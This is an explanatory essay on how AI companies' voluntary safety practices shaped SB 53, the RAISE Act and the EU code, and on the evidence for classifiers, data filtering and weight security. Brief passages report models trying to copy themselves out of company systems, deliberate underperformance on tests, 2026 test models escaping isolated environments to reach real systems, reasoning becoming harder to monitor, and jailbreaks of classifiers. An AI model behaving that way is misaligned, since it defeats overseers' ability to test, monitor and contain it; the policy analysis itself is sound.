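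Developers who release their models' weights can't rely on a classifier that runs alongside the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifier out. A law requiring every developer to use such classifiers would in effect require these developers to find another method or stop releasing weights.

The 1% figure for computing also leaves out the work that staff did across the company, which Holden Karnofsky, who helped carry out the policy at Anthropic, has described. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into each product and keep them running as both changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided on exemptions, and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result had been worth so much effort.

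### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out the AI Act's duties, which apply from 10²⁵ operations unless the AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter. Meta declined to sign the code and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

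The table compares earlier company practice with the main duties. It draws on *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) and *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Practice | Before the laws | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic from 2023, then others | publish one and follow it | adopt one |
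| Report on a new model | common, but uneven in detail | publish one | submit one |
| Classifiers against weapons misuse | Anthropic and some others | describe safeguards of any kind | manage the risk by a method of the developer's choice |
| Protecting the weights | Anthropic defends against skilled criminals and similar groups | describe the protection and keep to it | defend at least against outsiders other than states, and against insiders |
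| Outside testing | voluntary | describe the use of outsiders | required for new models, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | no dedicated state or EU channel | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The duties to publish a framework and to report on new models are clear cases of codification, in which a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty. A developer can meet SB 53's reporting duty with a system card, the document that many companies already published with each new model. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches "while vigorously competing at the frontier". Anthropic was making a feasibility argument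 while the bill was still under negotiation, and the argument addressed the cost of complying as well as whether companies could comply.

Anthropic's classifiers had been running on a commercial model for about four months when legislators finished SB 53, but the law only requires a developer to describe whatever safeguards it has.

Legislators have good reasons not to write such classifiers into law. A 2025 law requiring one classifier for requests and another for answers would have locked in a design that Anthropic's researchers replaced within months. Legislators could instead have set a maximum failure rate, much as Congress limited car emissions. But car makers had an agreed test, and a classifier's failure rate depends on who attacks it, for how long and for what reward. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped more than 95% of the machine-written attacks, but participants in the public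 test got past the guarded model's safeguards in less than a week.

The EU code is stricter about protecting model weights. Its minimum is close to the ASL-3 standard Anthropic had announced two months before the code came out, which is also aimed at attackers other than states. The code goes slightly further on insider threats, which it defines to include models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Anthropic had said it still needed to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The drafters may have based their minimum on what companies could do, or the drafters and Anthropic may have started from the same list of likely thieves.

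Outside testing is also firmer in the code, which recommends giving testers at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must write more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year. This goes beyond common practice, so a state can pass rules that require more than companies already do.

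The amount of evidence that developers can comply depends on what an auditor has to do. Checking whether a company has followed its own procedures is easier, and Anthropic already has an outside party do this once a year for its main procedural commitments, according to Williams and Freund. Judging whether the company's safety reasoning is sound is much harder. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, but that review covered only one report by one company.

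Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that reviewers may also be scarce. But a legal duty to buy audits gives people a reason to start auditing organisations, as the 1970 limits gave companies a reason to build catalytic converters. The first completed audits will give other states better evidence than was available when Illinois wrote its law, if the auditors publish enough for others to learn from.

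### A law that lets a company promise little

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged the main weakness of SB 53, which is that it sets no standards for what developers disclose. The bill only requires them to explain "whether and how" they assess and limit catastrophic risks, so a company could comply by saying that it does very little and then doing what it said.

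The penalties may encourage vague promises. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so every specific promise is a legal risk. Suppose company A promises to have outsiders attack its classifiers every three months, and company B promises to test its safeguards "as appropriate". If both test once a year, A has broken the law but B probably hasn't, so A's lawyers will recommend B's wording for the next edition.

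Some parts of the law discourage empty frameworks. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks. It must review its framework every year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. Journalists and researchers can also compare companies' frameworks, which makes an empty one embarrassing. New York's demand for more detail should help, as would the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements if that bill passed.

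Anthropic now meets its legal duties mainly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. There may be an ordinary administrative reason for this, but it also allows a company to set ambitious goals in a document that the government can't enforce.

### How far the policy shaped the laws

Anthropic claims that the principles behind its policy and similar ones "helped to inform" early AI rules, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. Williams and Freund, who are outside the company, make the stronger claim that such frameworks served as a foundation for these rules, but they don't cite a legislator or drafter who says so.

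The structure of SB 53 supports the claim. Frameworks under the law must cover the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards required at those thresholds, the security of the weights and the company's internal governance. The 2023 policy covers the same subjects. The law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report violations, as Anthropic's policy does.

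The legislature's documents credit sources other than company policies. The committee's analysis says SB 53 "draws inspiration from" SB 1047 (the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024), the EU AI Act and the report Newsom commissioned after the veto. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also describes the bill as an attempt to codify that report's recommendations. Company policies may have influenced SB 53 indirectly through these sources, since SB 1047 also required written safety protocols and came after Anthropic's policy. But nobody has traced that influence in detail, and people worried about dangerous capabilities could arrive at thresholds and safeguards independently.

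The committee also drew an argument from company practice that Anthropic doesn't mention. In its analysis, the committee complained that the documents companies publish with new models vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than they are. Voluntary reporting had shown that companies could publish this information, but they did so unevenly, which was a reason to make reporting compulsory.

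Some law would probably have passed without Anthropic's policy. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and sets up an official channel for reporting incidents, and legislators didn't need a developer to demonstrate either. The report Newsom commissioned justified disclosure partly by the history of the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about cancer. In Europe, the AI Act already obliged developers to assess and mitigate serious risks, so officials would have needed a code anyway. The policy's most likely contribution was to the form of these laws. Without a familiar model to copy, legislators might have required general safety reports with no thresholds, or something more prescriptive that a governor would veto.

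The veto of SB 1047 is poor evidence that feasibility decided the outcome. The bill would have required safety measures before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it was not based on enough evidence. A working safeguard would not have answered either objection. But SB 53 also singles out models by computing power, and he signed it. That suggests SB 53's lighter burden mattered more than he acknowledged in the message, and the burden was lighter largely because companies were already doing much of what SB 53 required.

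Karnofsky drew a similar conclusion from his policy discussions. In his experience, officials cared a great deal about which safety practices were feasible without slowing the industry down too much. He also acknowledged that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under defined conditions. He is not a neutral witness, since he helped to invent these policies, but the second observation is unfavorable to them.

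### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a very different one, version 3.0. The company said it had been able to introduce the level 3 safeguards by itself and at reasonable cost, but might not be able to do the same for higher levels. It said some of the strongest protections in the old policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action".

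The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The level 3 protections remain company commitments, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It added regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of public goals that it describes as nonbinding. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is similar. Another version took effect in July.

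In the rewrite, Anthropic, the best-known demonstrator in AI safety, makes an infeasibility claim of its own, which opponents of regulation can quote. Part of the claim is technical. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable nation-states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A law requiring that protection would not by itself make it possible.

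The rest is about economic feasibility, which a law could change. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would overtake it and it would lose its ability to do safety research. If a law required every developer it could reach to pause under the same conditions, none of them would fall behind the others. So the claim that a safeguard is economically infeasible for one company alone can be an argument for requiring it of everyone. Williams and Freund argue that by its own logic Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strong regulation.

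They also report another of the company's justifications. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to adopt very burdensome measures or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare this. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had felt this pressure, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that Anthropic had written the rule itself. A law creates the same incentive if it attaches a burdensome duty to a threshold and lets the developer decide when a model has crossed it.

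Karnofsky defended the change as a correction of a design mistake. The old targets were based on what would make the risk low, without considering whether anyone could meet them. He thought level 3 had worked because protecting against jailbreaks was ambitious but turned out to be achievable, and the goal got many departments to cooperate. The higher levels might have required a pause of several years, and he saw staff respond to them with projects unlikely to succeed or with ordinary gradual improvements. He hoped the new approach would also produce better evidence for regulators. If companies adopt more safety measures that don't slow them down, governments can require more over time.

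This modest version of the feasibility argument has a drawback. A company that demonstrates only measures that don't slow it down will never produce evidence about those that do, and some of those may be the important ones.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain promises it would not honour, and they valued the new reports. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency, and that Anthropic would mostly be judging itself.

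SB 53 was already in force and didn't prevent the rewrite. It requires a developer to have a framework and follow it, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

### Whether voluntary policies displaced stronger rules

Some critics think that voluntary policies have done more harm than good. They argue that companies offered politicians these policies as a convenient alternative to binding limits, that politicians wrote them into law, and that Anthropic then dropped the commitment to pause that had made them look serious. Complaints about backsliding began before Anthropic dropped that commitment. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared in May 2025, just before the company launched Claude Opus 4.

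The order of events fits this account, but other evidence doesn't. When the California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had voluntary policies, so the policies had not persuaded a majority of legislators that a strict law was unnecessary. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the alternatives he cited in his veto message were government ones, including guidance that a federal institute was preparing.

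The later cuts to SB 53 have a simpler explanation, which is that legislators made them to address opposition. They dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Even then, two industry groups were listed as opposed and three more wanted further amendments, though some may not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill. If companies had successfully used voluntary policies to head off regulation, the industry would presumably have been more satisfied with the result.

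Displacement could still have happened less visibly. A legislator who sees that the leading companies all publish frameworks may conclude that responsible regulation means requiring companies to publish them, and never ask for more. Nobody would record that as a decision, so the absence of evidence for displacement is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

California's next steps will be more informative. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which developers SB 53 covers. It has no duty to make recommendations about what those developers must do, so requiring classifiers, or anything else a company has since shown to be feasible, would take a new bill.

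## Whether a feasible practice is needed, works and keeps working

A legislator who wanted California to require classifiers could cite Anthropic's results as evidence that a large developer can run them cheaply. She would still have to argue that the risk is serious enough, that classifiers reduce it, and that they will keep reducing it as models improve. These are the fourth, fifth and sixth premises of the feasibility argument. Showing that a practice is possible doesn't directly support any of them.

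### Whether the risk is serious enough

Anthropic once hoped that if its own tests showed a model could help someone produce a biological weapon, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. In February 2026 it said that this had mostly not worked, because its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high.

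The ambiguity arises because developers can't test the dangerous task itself and use proxy tasks instead, such as answering questions about virology. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a poor score is reassuring only if the testers have thought of every route to serious harm, a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one, and the testers have got the model to do its best. A model that deliberately underperformed would invalidate the test. A good score may overstate the danger, because knowing the answers may be only a small part of making a weapon.

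Barnett and Thiergart would make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and would halt development if outside experts found the justification inadequate. Under that rule, ambiguity would count against the developer. Anthropic responded to ambiguity more mildly, by applying its level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

One way to find out how much a good score matters is to test whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked.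 The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Growing cells succeeded for 69% of AI users and 55% of the others, though this difference could also be due to chance. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

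The main comparison provides little evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a later analysis, which estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might make beginners a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

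Opponents of mandatory safeguards can quote the 5.2% and 6.6%, and supporters can quote the 2.62, but both would be leaving out how artificial the conditions were. The laboratory was fully equipped, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and set up the equipment. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and people have since become more practised at it.

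Most of the models also came out before the trial began in June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Anthropic, which had itself supported a large laboratory trial, complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Even a precise multiplier wouldn't settle whether a safeguard is worth requiring, because no laboratory trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they would be to succeed without AI, or how much damage they would do. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to start an epidemic, each with a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and an epidemic would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage without AI is $2 billion a year. If AI multiplied everyone's chance by 1.42, it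 would rise by $840 million. At 2.62 it would rise by about $3.2 billion, and at 0.74 it would fall. All three multipliers are within the trial's interval.

The cost of the safeguard affects how much of this a legislator needs to know. A safeguard that removed half of the added risk would be worth having at a multiplier of 1.42 if it cost the industry $50 million a year, but not even at 2.62 if it cost $5 billion. So a demonstration that a safeguard is cheap lends some indirect support to the fourth premise, because a cheap measure needs less evidence of danger to justify it.

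### From carrying out a practice to reducing harm

A developer can count the dangerous requests its classifier blocks, but not the attacks this prevents. It is easy to overlook that prevented attacks have to be inferred from blocked requests, and in other fields such inferences have often been wrong.

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright 2012) describes a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that combined extra food for children with lessons for their mothers. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall. Bangladesh copied the programme, but according to an assessment by Save the Children, malnutrition after six years was just as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it.

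The organisers had carried out the practice, and the mothers had learned from the lessons. But many families gave the child the project's food in place of its usual share, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge of the food, so the mothers often didn't make these decisions.

Cartwright, a philosopher of science, distinguishes between "it works somewhere" and "it will work for us". A good trial can prove the first. To get to the second, she argues, four things have to carry over:

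1. **The causal principle.** Whatever produced the effect in the first place must also operate in the second.
2. **The supporting factors.** Few policies work by themselves. Lessons about food are useless to a family that has none.
3. **The role that each part plays.** The project's food was a supplement in India and often a replacement in Bangladesh, though it was the same food.
4. **The chain of steps.** Every link between the policy and the result has to hold.

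She adds that no amount of rigour in the original trial makes up for a missing item.

The causal principle behind classifiers probably carries over to a smaller AI developer, since one company's language model is much like another's, but the supporting factors may be missing. Anthropic had people to update the classifiers, try to break them and deal with customers who had been wrongly blocked. A company of 20 people could install similar software but then let it go out of date.

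A classifier prevents harm only if the person it turns away can't get equally good help elsewhere. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models and nine of them run a perfect classifier. An attacker who tries the companies in random order will need five or six attempts on average to reach the unguarded model. The nine classifiers achieve very little, but adding a tenth would stop him completely. This supports a rule that covers every company, and it means that one company's results can understate what the same practice would achieve if the law required it. It also suggests exempting developers whose models are too weak to help an attacker, because he would gain nothing by turning to them.

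Officials often look for evidence from places similar to their own, but Cartwright argues in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011) that this is hard when nobody knows which similarities matter. She thinks it is better to know why something works. For example, magnets attract iron almost everywhere, so they don't need to be tested in every town, though a magnet will fail if the load is too heavy. The same reasoning helps with AI models that anyone can download.

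### Models with openly released weights

A classifier, like the food in Bangladesh, can play different roles in different settings. It is a barrier while a company runs the model on its own computers, but once users can download the weights, they can run the model without it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as trivial to disable. Safeguards trained into the model last a little longer, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. People have already made thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards removed.

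A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be flawed. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it has no control over copies people already have.

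A developer of open-weight models could therefore say that no safeguard survives release. Evidence that Anthropic's classifiers work well doesn't refute this claim, so a different demonstration is needed.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from that text.

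The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. In the strict version, the researchers removed all of these documents, which made up about 8% of the main training text. In a more selective version, a small classifier was run on the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and those it classified as harmless were kept. This cut removals in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

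The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid a leading alternative to filtering, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

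This is decent evidence against the claim that no safeguard survives release. The result also has a plausible explanation, of the kind Cartwright recommends looking for. Safety training tends to hide knowledge that the model still has, so a little fine-tuning brings it back, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject.

An attacker can still teach it, though, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $100, and an attack ten times as long would cost about $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The text they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

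Attackers can also give the model the information themselves. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Another technique, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, made models less able to use such passages, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who has already found the right document may not gain much from the model.

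The models were small, deliberately undertrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for a leading model. Casper and O'Brien's later review of the field cites a version of filtering for gpt-oss that was ineffective. The review also finds that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or for tendencies such as rudeness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though it relies partly on the same experiments.

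Even within biology, it is unclear whether the result carries over to every kind of model. Some models learn from the sequences of proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text, and their developers often leave out data on viruses as a safeguard. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering. The study trains protein models of several sizes on filtered data and measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability by fine-tuning. It also cites encouraging research on small language models, in which filtering had a greater effect as the models got larger.

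Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate scientists. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company that keeps its weights private could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users an unfiltered one. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, because anyone could download the unfiltered model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats filtering training data as one of the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone. Developers must filter the data before training, so a rule requiring it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. The rule would reduce harm only once new models are good enough that attackers no longer want the old ones.

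### When a routine practice stops working

*Causal inference and random trials* (2013) quotes a warning by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie that causal principles differ "from time to time" as well as between places. A policy that once worked in a place may therefore no longer work there, and in AI this can happen within a year.

Developers routinely test models in isolated computer environments, so that a model trying to break into a system attacks only a practice target. Few people would have called this infeasible. Yet in 2026 it failed at several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and their models reached real systems belonging to other organisations. Some of these tests were badly configured, so the companies had not fully carried out the practice they thought they were following. But a mistake that is harmless with a weak model can be serious with one that can find and exploit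 it, so years of uneventful tests on weaker models were poor evidence that isolation would work for stronger ones.

Monitoring can become less effective without visibly failing. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI found its newest model's reasoning harder to monitor. The developer of such a model can still run the monitor on every answer and truthfully report doing so, even though the monitor catches less. Compliance with a law that required only monitoring would not reveal the change.

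*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety arguments stay valid longer in older industries than in AI. An aircraft control system follows a specification and gives the same output for the same input, so its safety argument remains largely valid until someone changes the design. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may not know when that model has changed. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update their safety arguments continually with new test results.

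The work needed to meet a security standard can grow even if the standard stays the same. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states when stealing the weights is a top priority for them, and RAND judged that nobody could achieve it at the time. If thieves get better tools, a company that reached level 3 last year may fall below it even though its security hasn't changed.

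RAND's judgement limits what a legislator can demand today, but it applies to 2024 and may not hold later. A law that assumed level 5 would never be possible could be as mistaken as one that required it within a month.

### The cost of waiting for proof

A legislator who takes these doubts seriously might decide to wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting can be self-defeating, because some rules would produce the missing evidence. They compare recent calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

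They distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule.

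They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, whistleblower protection, and reporting of serious incidents. In February 2025, they found that the European Union had at least partly adopted all but one. The United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since added others at state level.

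The argument is strongest where companies have a reason not to know about a risk. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help someone sue them. If keeping such records is voluntary, careful companies create evidence against themselves. Regulators may therefore wait a long time for companies to document the risk without being required to.

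It is weaker on cost. Casper and colleagues say that the burdens are generally light and that leading developers have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding measures. This is itself a feasibility argument, and a public commitment doesn't demonstrate that a measure is feasible. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an outside risk assessment needs experts who may be hard to find. A process rule can also result in documents that provide no evidence. For example, a developer could publish a vague framework under SB 53.

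Still, the distinction helps with the six premises. A duty to report incidents needs little proof that the risk is high, far less than a ban on releasing certain models, because reporting is partly a way to find out how high the risk is.

### Rules that allow for these limits

Drafters can also limit the damage a rule does if one of the premises is wrong. One way is to require a result and leave the method open, as Congress did with car emissions in 1970. A law could require that a model give no serious help with biological weapons, even after an attacker has spent a certain amount of time and money trying to get it. A company could then comply with a classifier, filtered training data or a method nobody has invented yet.

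The result is hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test of weapons-related biology, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They removed the questions that models could answer without knowledge of the subject, but a regulator who had written the original test into law would have been measuring the wrong thing.

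Phased dates help when a practice works on a small scale and nobody knows whether it will spread. California's quota for electric cars was to rise in steps, and the first step would have helped show whether the next was realistic. When the state dropped the early steps, it spared manufacturers from meeting them but lost that evidence. For filtered training data, a first phase could cover only models whose training begins after a certain date, since developers can't filter what a model has already learned.

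Airliner evacuation rules are a good example of renewed demonstration. In the United States, the maker of an airliner with more than 44 seats must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the exits. A success with one type of aircraft doesn't automatically count for the next. The regulator may accept analysis and smaller tests instead of a full evacuation, which saves money when a new version differs little from an old one.

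An AI law could similarly make developers repeat the important tests for each generation of models. Deciding when a new model is similar enough to an earlier one to skip them would be harder, because two versions that look alike on paper may behave differently. The tests would also have to be quick, since repeating an eight-week laboratory trial for every release would delay useful products and might still be inconclusive. A regulator could require automated attacks on every new model and run the slow studies less often, to check whether the quick tests are still valid.

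Expiry clauses guard against rules that are no longer useful by ending them on a set date unless legislators renew them. This forces legislators to look at the evidence again, but it also means a rule can lapse when nobody has found it useless. For example, a US programme that required plants to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists lost its legal authority in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote.

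An expiry clause therefore favours whoever benefits from inaction. A drafter can reduce this problem by letting only the technical details expire. The duty to prevent serious help with weapons would remain in force, while the list of accepted tests and methods would lapse every two years unless the regulator confirmed that they still worked. If the regulator missed the deadline, developers would have to justify their own methods until it issued a new list.
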